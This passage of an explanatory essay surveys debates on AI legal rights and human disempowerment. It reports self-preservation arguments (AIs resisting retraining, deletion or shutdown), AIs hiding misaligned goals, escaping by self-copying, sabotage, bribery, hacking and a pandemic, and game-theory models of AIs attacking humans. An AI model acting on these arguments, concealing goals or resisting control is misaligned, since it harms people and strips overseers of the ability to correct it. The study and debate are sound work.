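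In the same discussion, Barnett compared two ways the people of a country can lose influence. Immigration reduces their share of political and economic power, but trade with the newcomers can make everyone richer. A foreign army also reduces their power, and takes away their freedom by force. He complained that people who warn of "human disempowerment" often fail to say which they mean.

Buck Shlegeris, who works with Greenblatt on AI control, said he mostly meant the malign kind and would not normally call the immigration case disempowerment. He imagined AIs first sabotaging an AI company in ways that would be crimes if humans did them, then gaining power over humanity by means such as buying weapons, bribing people, hacking and interfering in elections, and possibly killing many people. He thought it plausible that the surviving humans would be better off on average.

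Nearly all of Shlegeris's concern was about AIs breaking laws to gain power, but he would still be scared if they were guaranteed not to. Most of his concerns would disappear if AIs were also guaranteed never to lie, which is more than people ask of each other. The guarantee against lying would also address part of the propaganda example, since people whom AIs have deceived into giving up power have not freely agreed to it. It would not cover an AI that persuaded people using only true statements.

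Barnett objected that an AI with no rights can hardly seek independence without breaking the law. He compared it to an escaped prisoner who wants only to live quietly, or a 14-year-old who runs away from home and takes a job. Shlegeris clarified that he meant acts that would be illegal for a human. By that standard, an AI could run its own software consultancy, save up for paperclips and refuse to hand over its property, but it could not copy itself out of its developer's computers without permission. He admitted that this counted some acts of self-determination as crimes, which felt "kind of messed up".

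Barnett and Shlegeris therefore disagree more about how likely a bad outcome is than about what would be bad. But immigration is a reassuring comparison partly because immigrants usually arrive slowly enough for a country to adjust. A commenter on the same post worried that AIs with rights would multiply very fast, gain the vote and leave humans with little wealth or control. Barnett replied that human population growth would eventually have the same result, since growth of 1 percent a year would multiply the population more than 10<sup>43</sup> times in 10,000 years. He suggested limiting population growth, or relying on property rights and rising prices to discourage it. However, people alive now have good reason to care whether this takes ten years or ten thousand.

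### Whether it matters what the AIs want

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) rejects the idea that humans should keep power simply because they are human. He leans towards preference utilitarianism, which judges actions by how well they satisfy the preferences of everyone affected. On this view, an AI with coherent long-term preferences counts morally even though it is made of silicon rather than cells. Barnett notes that people let children grow into free adults and gain power, and he sees no good reason to refuse the same freedom to an AI with a similar mind.

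His main analogy is with genetic engineering. Suppose parents wanted to "align" an engineered child so that it existed only to serve them. If the child developed a harmless wish of its own, such as collecting paperclips, they would replace the child or rewrite its mind. Most people would be horrified, and Barnett thinks people who talk about aligning AI often recommend the same treatment. He accepts that AIs are less familiar than children and that people should extend freedoms to them gradually, with limits on dangerous behaviour.

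Someone could agree with all of this and still fear a peaceful takeover. She might give an AI's interests the same weight as a human's and respect an engineered human's right to collect paperclips, but also think that a universe containing little except paperclips would be a terrible waste, however much its owners liked it.

Barnett replies to her that a universe of paperclips is unlikely, because he expects advanced AIs to develop preferences as diverse and complex as human ones. But he admits that AIs are much less predictable than children. He also appeals to preference utilitarianism, which implies that satisfying the paperclip collectors' preferences would be good whatever they collected. She rejects that theory, however, and the argument against discriminating by material gives her no reason to accept it.

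Preference utilitarianism also offers less support for independent AIs than Barnett suggests. One commenter observed that training shapes what AIs want, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if it had legal rights, would sign them back to its developer Anthropic on request. If developers can choose an AI's preferences, they could create AIs that want to help humans. Helping would then satisfy the preferences of both, while an equal number of equally contented AIs that wanted to collect paperclips would satisfy mainly their own. A preference utilitarian should therefore usually favour creating the helpful AIs. People who are horrified by the idea of engineered servants must have a reason other than preference utilitarianism, such as a belief that people should not design others to serve them.

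The researcher Guillaume Corlouer objected that AIs might have sophisticated abilities but no experiences, in which case satisfying their preferences might not matter. Barnett had argued in the post that consciousness is common among animals and probably comes with the abilities an agent needs to perceive the world and plan ahead. But he also wrote that preferences can give a being moral worth even if it cannot feel pleasure and pain as humans do. That is hard to reconcile with his 2024 concession that a future without sentience could be worthless, because such a future might still be full of satisfied preferences.

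In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) disagree with Barnett on both points. They argue that human-like rights require consciousness, and that current neural networks are unlikely to have it because of their architecture. Even if frontier AIs were conscious, Hoel and Aguirre think their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, partly because these systems increasingly work as swarms. If they are right, handing the future to AIs like today's would risk the outcome Barnett concedes would be worthless.

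### The fate of the aristocrats

Barnett's historical model for peaceful disempowerment is the landed aristocracy, which lost its dominance over one or two centuries of industrialization. Many aristocrats grew richer by investing in the new industries, and most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Humans could likewise lose influence as a group while individual people prospered. But aristocrats had generations to adapt, whereas the switch to AI labour in Barnett's May 2023 comment takes ten years at most.

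Lukas Finnveden doubted that AIs would ever gain wealth in this way. He argued that aristocrats lost their share because other people earned good wages, but AIs are easy to copy, and some copies would work for no more than their running costs. Most people would also rather use an obedient AI than pay an independent one. Barnett replied that AIs might earn more than their running costs until they became common, or for longer if regulation made new ones expensive. For example, he said GPT-4o could hypothetically earn $20 a month and pay for its own hosting.

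Barnett also described how an AI could become independent by accident. After a billionaire's death, an AI built to serve them might keep doing what it believed its owner wanted and resist anyone who tried to take control of it. If it also kept control of the fortune, it would be rich without having earned wages. Finnveden's objection therefore suggests that a peaceful takeover through wages is less likely, but inheritance and investment remain possible routes.

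### The charge of self-serving reasoning

In 2025, Jan Kulveit, who studies how humans might gradually lose influence to AI, attacked a Mechanize blog post that argued the automation of all jobs was inevitable and people should speed it up. He called it an example of clever people doing evil things and finding reasons to see themselves as heroes. He thought the post ignored the possibility that humanity could get better at collectively choosing its technologies, and suspected that people who had staked their careers and fortunes on automation would try hard not to see that possibility.

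Someone replied that the founders had held similar views well before they started the company. Kulveit answered by quoting Barnett's May 2023 comment, which made much the same prediction but called the outcome very bad and suggested that AI forecasts might help people avoid it. Barnett said his views had changed on several questions, but less than Kulveit inferred. He quoted his other 2023 comment, in which he called a peaceful takeover good.

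The dates support Barnett on the moral question. He published his defence of peaceful disempowerment in January 2025 and had been making similar arguments since at least July 2024. He had already left Epoch AI when Fortune reported on Mechanize's launch. Kulveit's narrower point still holds, because Barnett saw a way to avoid the outcome in 2023 and Mechanize's post didn't mention it. Neither point settles whether Barnett's argument is right.

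In his reply, Barnett distinguished violent disempowerment, which he considers bad, from peaceful or voluntary disempowerment, which he thinks will probably be good or at least neutral. He still considered his May 2023 story the most likely way for AI to go wrong, but it doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the transfer of power begins voluntarily and people later can't undo it.

### When AIs buy the farmland

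More recently, Barnett has centred his case on the people alive today. Discussing Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to deploy superintelligent AI, he said he gave substantial weight to person-affecting views, which judge an outcome by how it affects particular people, not by how many people it brings into existence. He argued that a pause would harm billions of people by delaying medical progress. He said that if each of more than 10<sup>23</sup> potential future people counted, everyone alive today would be a rounding error. He admitted that his case for acceleration depends "in large part on the risk being low", though he would reject this way of counting future people even if the risk were higher.

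If Barnett is right to give present people priority, Carlsmith's question about the value of the far future matters less. But the satisfied preferences of future AIs also matter less, and much of Barnett's moral argument depends on them. The case for a lawful transfer then depends mainly on how it affects the humans who live through it.

A commenter in the Kulveit discussion asked about a case in which AIs break no laws and use no violence, but buy up farmland for other purposes until large numbers of people can no longer provide for themselves. Barnett said that mass destitution and death would be bad whether humans or AIs caused it, but he did not expect giving AIs legal rights to lead to it. He thought automation would create so much wealth that providing for everyone would be easy. He expected people to live on interest, dividends, sales of assets, government welfare, charity and help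 from relatives, or on jobs such as childcare where customers prefer a human.

People who own little would have to rely on welfare, charity, relatives or the few remaining jobs. The commenter thought those jobs would be negligible in number compared with the people who now depend on work, and did not want to leave more than 90 percent of humanity needing welfare or charity. People who no longer do useful work also lose bargaining power, so a richer economy need not produce more of what they want. Land makes the problem harder because automation can make manufactured goods cheap but does not create more land. Barnett's answer therefore works only if humans own enough to keep up with what AIs will pay for land, or if growing food comes to require much less land.

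Another participant thought Barnett was looking at the wrong kind of power, because the powerful have always needed the labour of the masses and have usually treated them badly anyway. In this view, ordinary people were treated better once firearms made mass armies valuable, and will lose that better treatment when AI weapons make those armies useless. Someone objected that modern armies are already small and could crush much larger uprisings, but that economic power and culture hold them back. This reply does little to help Barnett's argument, since most humans would be giving up their economic power.

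## Legal rights and property for AIs as a way to keep the peace (from December 2024)

An AI with goals of its own currently has no lawful way to pursue them. It cannot own money, sign a binding contract or sue anyone, and its owner may retrain or delete it at will. In December 2024, Barnett proposed changing this, mainly to keep humans safe.

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett predicted that AIs able to plan far ahead and act independently would probably appear in large numbers within about ten years, and that some would be misaligned. He expected them to arrive before any AI was strong enough to take over the world. A misaligned AI too weak to take over would have reason to hide its goals, and perhaps to escape by copying itself onto computers its owner does not control, as in the standard takeover story. Economic rights (to own property, make contracts and sue) would give it a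 safer option. It could negotiate openly, sell its work and spend the proceeds. Barnett thinks the policy would also do little harm if AIs were aligned, because they could give their earnings to the people they serve.

Barnett would not grant AIs every right they asked for, such as a right to steal or harm people, and he thinks it wise to keep some controls on them. He also thought the language models of 2024 were not ready for rights. They had no stable goals, so threats of punishment or promises of freedom would not have influenced them.

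The proposal differs from the campaign for AI welfare, which seeks to protect AIs from suffering. In *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, Barnett (2025) compares welfare laws to laws against child abuse, which protect people who cannot manage alone. Rights give people control over their own lives and resources, and he argues that capable AIs will resemble adults more than children or animals. One reader objected that this shifts attention from the most vulnerable AIs to the most powerful, and that being tortured is worse than being unable to start a business. Barnett replied that an AI that owned the hardware it ran on would be harder to torture. Such ownership would help AIs able to use a court, but not the simpler ones that worried the reader.

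### Why both sides attack in Salib and Goldstein's model

Barnett drew on *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a paper by Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, which the Virginia Law Review published in 2026. Salib and Goldstein model humans and misaligned AIs as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. Shutting AIs down or retraining them counts as a human attack. The AIs have "moderate power", meaning that they could win a conflict but could also lose it.

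| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters. If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If the AIs hold back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AIs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

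The model treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another, a simplification Barnett criticized in the chess analogy. Salib and Goldstein reply that models of war between nations simplify in the same way, and that many copies of one AI might act as a single player.

They first test whether basic protections, such as a ban on deleting AIs, would be enough. Humans could still make the AIs work for them all the time. In the model, AIs that obey get 1,500 and the humans who exploit them get 3,500. The AIs do better by obeying than by fighting, and humans do better by exploiting AIs than by leaving them alone, so there is no war. But this peace is fragile. If a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have only 3,999 to share with obedient AIs. The AIs need more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement, so no division works.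 AIs would also doubt that humans would keep their promise of protection, because every improvement in the AIs' treatment would leave humans with less.

Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. A treaty against attacking would be useless, since a successful attack might leave no court to sue in. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and either side can end the trading at any time by attacking. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful surprise attack.

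This calculation ignores discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth a fraction *r* less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/*r*. This exceeds 5,000 only if *r* is below 0.0006, or 0.06 percent per trade. Two sides that trade millions of times a year could easily meet this condition, but not if they thought trade was likely to end soon, because that has the same effect as a steep discount. The model also requires that neither side know which trade will be the last, since each would want to attack just before it.

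Even when the conditions hold, trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. A side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting rights while AIs are still weak, because humans would then be giving up something they could have kept, which would make their wish to cooperate more believable.

### If human labour loses its value

Humans and AIs can trade only while humans have something to sell. Humans could sell land and other resources for a while, but Salib and Goldstein admit that rights would stop protecting humans once those were sold, unless human labour was still valuable to AIs.

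They argue that it could be, even if AIs were better at every job. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but hires a slower accountant for $300 because her half hour is worth $500. An AI short of computer chips might likewise hire humans to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. But an AI short of energy, which humans also need, would gain more by seizing the power supply and letting humans, in the paper's words, "starve in the dark" than by hiring them.

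The argument also fails for an AI so strong that it could win while losing almost nothing. Rights might even help produce one, since a moderately powerful AI could use its earnings to become much stronger and then attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. For example, AIs could not improve themselves without human oversight, and they could not invest in weapons. They would also have no right to reproduce freely or keep their activities private. These restrictions would make the proposal safer, but AIs might be better at hiding violations than regulators are at finding them.

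### Rules that AIs would still want to break

In the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compared Barnett's proposal to stopping burglary by giving burglars the money. He argued that an AI banned from owning property will look for ways around the ban, and that an AI allowed to own property will instead look for ways around the bans on polluting, evading taxes or releasing a virus. For example, if a paperclip maximizer can make more paperclips by owning property, it may be able to make still more by also causing a pandemic.

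Barnett answered that the law can make cooperation the better choice for the vast majority of AIs, whatever they value. For example, a paperclip maximizer of roughly human ability would avoid theft because it could not make paperclips if it were imprisoned or switched off. He granted that this would not deter an AI that valued stealing for its own sake, but he expected such AIs to be rare.

Byrnes replied with the example of an AI whose human business partners are managing their side of a contract badly. The AI expects to double its wealth if they die in a pandemic, and has a 40 percent chance of being caught if it starts one. If it lost everything when caught, the crime would leave it with an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth. An AI that values wealth linearly would commit the crime, but one that values wealth by its square root would not, since 0.6 × √2 is about 0.85, which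 is less than 1. Bargaining offers no good solution, because the AI would have to threaten people openly with a pandemic, and paying it off would invite more threats.

Barnett thought starting a pandemic would be a bad idea for AIs in the near future, because it would damage the economy and surviving humans would retaliate. He again argued that humans would later be too weak to be worth attacking. This addresses the fear that AIs will see humans as a threat, but not Byrnes's example, in which the humans are merely in the way of a profit.

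Byrnes also argued that human law works largely because most people care about fitting in. They rarely consider theft or murder, let alone spend months working out how to get away with it. If about 1 percent of people don't care about norms, the rest can restrain them, but if 99 percent of AIs don't care, the police, judges and tax inspectors may not care either. Barnett replied that people learned to respect property and contracts because cheating usually fails, and that AIs facing similar problems should learn the same lesson. He pointed out that students began cheating with ChatGPT as soon as it worked, and expected schools to respond with measures such as supervised work. But schools can respond because the teachers aren't cheating too, whereas Byrnes worries about a society in which the enforcers have the same incentives as the offenders.

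### Paying AIs without giving them rights

Buck Shlegeris wanted AI companies to pay AIs for their work while using security measures to stop them from abusing their access, much as a bank pays its tellers and prevents them from stealing. He was unsure whether property rights for AIs would be good overall, but leaned towards making those rights easier to obtain.

Barnett thought payment would fail without enforceable rights, though he did not object to payment itself. He asked readers to imagine being a human created by aliens in a laboratory. The aliens say they may freeze you if you admit to goals they dislike, but that they will revive and compensate you one day. You could not hold them to this, and you could do nothing for your goals while frozen. He thought an AI would see a company's promise the same way, and might prefer to rebel.

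Shlegeris agreed that legal enforcement would help, but thought it would only reduce a risk that exists in every deal. A government that grants rights can also take them away, and misaligned AIs would be unpopular owners of property. He is right that law does not offer certainty, but a company can break a private promise quietly, whereas repealing a law takes public action by many people. That difference could matter a great deal to an AI deciding whether to confess.

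A bigger problem for both proposals is his prediction that companies would probably never ask for an AI's consent, and that if an AI honestly refused to work, they would train it to stop refusing. Later posts continue the discussion, including *Making deals with early schemers* (June 2025), on bargains with AIs that secretly work against their developers, and *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (March 2026), on giving AIs what they want when that is easy to do.

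### Whether human wealth would stay safe

Barnett expects many humans to live on what they own once AIs do most of the work, so he has to explain why AIs would respect human property when they no longer need human labour. Byrnes argued that they would have no reason to. In his view, every AI could gain if they agreed to kill humans and divide their belongings, and very capable AIs should be able to reach such an agreement. Humans could try to pay the AIs not to do this, but humans would have less to offer each year, and eventually the best deal they could get would be a painless death.

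Barnett replied that even if AIs extorted money from humans, the economy would grow so much that humans would still be better off than if AIs had never existed. He admitted that he had not fully defended this claim. His better argument is that newer AIs will soon surpass today's AIs, so today's AIs may want a rule against robbing the less capable, just as people protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old.

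The writer Guive Assadi extends this reasoning to all property in *The case for AI property rights*. He asks why the other 49 US states don't seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of non-federal wealth, when they could change the Constitution or win a civil war. His main answer is that everyone else would then fear for their own property and stop working and investing. AIs that robbed humans would take the same risk. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, this one does not require human labour to be worth anything. Assadi adds that companies would have a stronger motive to solve alignment if AIs had rights, since only an aligned AI would choose to repay the cost of its training.

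The argument works only if AIs cannot easily replace the existing rule with one that protects AIs alone. Discussing the United States' seizure of Native American land, Assadi argues that breaking treaties with the Cherokee hurt the United States because other tribes became less willing to negotiate. But settlers still trusted their own titles, which suggests that owners can feel safe when they clearly belong to the protected group. Barnett's point about obsolescence supports his argument, because an AI that expects to fall behind newer models has reason to fear that a later rule will exclude it too, though an AI that can keep upgrading itself has less to fear.

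Assadi also says his argument depends on AI developing slowly enough for AIs to become part of the human economy. A single AI that surpassed everyone within days would have no other owners to reassure. He puts the chance of a runaway process in which AI software rapidly improves itself at 5 to 10 percent. The rapid progress METR reported in November 2026 leaves less time for AIs to come to depend on human institutions, though it doesn't prove that such a process is happening, since companies were also adding chips.

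Even perfectly secure property might not preserve much human influence. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), an essay posted on LessWrong in January 2025, argues that existing owners capture only part of the wealth that new industries create. If humans started out owning everything and lost 1 percent of their share to AIs in each round of growth, they would own about half after 69 rounds. The essay suggests that existing owners probably capture less than half of new value, which would make the decline much faster. Owners would also struggle to supervise companies run by AIs that knew far more about the business.

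*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* predicts that most humans will become much richer in absolute terms. Barnett agreed with nearly all of its main points. One reader of the essay replied that humans could keep most of their share if aligned AIs were as productive as independent ones, since the AIs working for them would then be fully devoted to making them richer.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a worse possibility. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60 percent of US national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of it. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. AIs might outbid humans for energy and raw materials as well as farmland. *Thoughts on Gradual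 Disempowerment* finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing, because humans who own capital would still have large incomes even if nobody earned wages. But it expects only a small fraction of humans to own capital. Assadi's argument offers no reassurance about the rest, because they would have little property to steal.

Human governments might also seize the wealth of AIs first. Salib and Goldstein consider the risk that governments would tax AIs so heavily that the AIs' rights became worthless. They note that few governments do this to foreign companies or to immigrants who cannot vote, because it would destroy the benefits of trading with them. Governments would be more tempted if most voters had lost their wages. The welfare payments that Barnett expects many people to live on would have to come largely from taxes on AIs or their owners. If AIs came to see those taxes as theft,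 they would have less reason to respect human property.

### The law in late 2026

The law has moved little towards Barnett's proposal. As *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) explains, AI agents are not generally legal persons, although the people or companies behind them may be liable for what they do. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting AIs legal personhood. California and New York have passed safety laws for the most advanced models, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that both laws refer to the risk of an AI doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This resembles the standard Shlegeris used for AI lawbreaking.

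Scholars disagree about how far AI rights should go. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should own their weights (the numbers that store what they have learned) and the computing power they need to exist, and that nobody should be able to take these away. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, among others, worry that giving AIs rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous one.

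Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that US law could give AIs rights and still allow the state to shut them down. If AIs had only corporate personhood, the state could dissolve them as it can dissolve a company. If they had the kind of personhood humans have, the state could still suspend them and save their data, much as it can quarantine people or hold them before trial, but permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. Suspension is roughly what the aliens threaten in Barnett's thought experiment, so an AI would need to trust that the courts would review its case and have it turned back on.

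Others reject the idea of rights altogether. On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AIs rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* in Catholic World News. A month earlier, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* in THE Journal described a draft code for Microsoft's models that puts human control above an AI's autonomy and requires models to accept shutdown. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Barnett's bargain would be unnecessary if such training left an AI with no wish to resist, but if the training failed, the AI would have the same reason to hide its goals that led him to propose rights.
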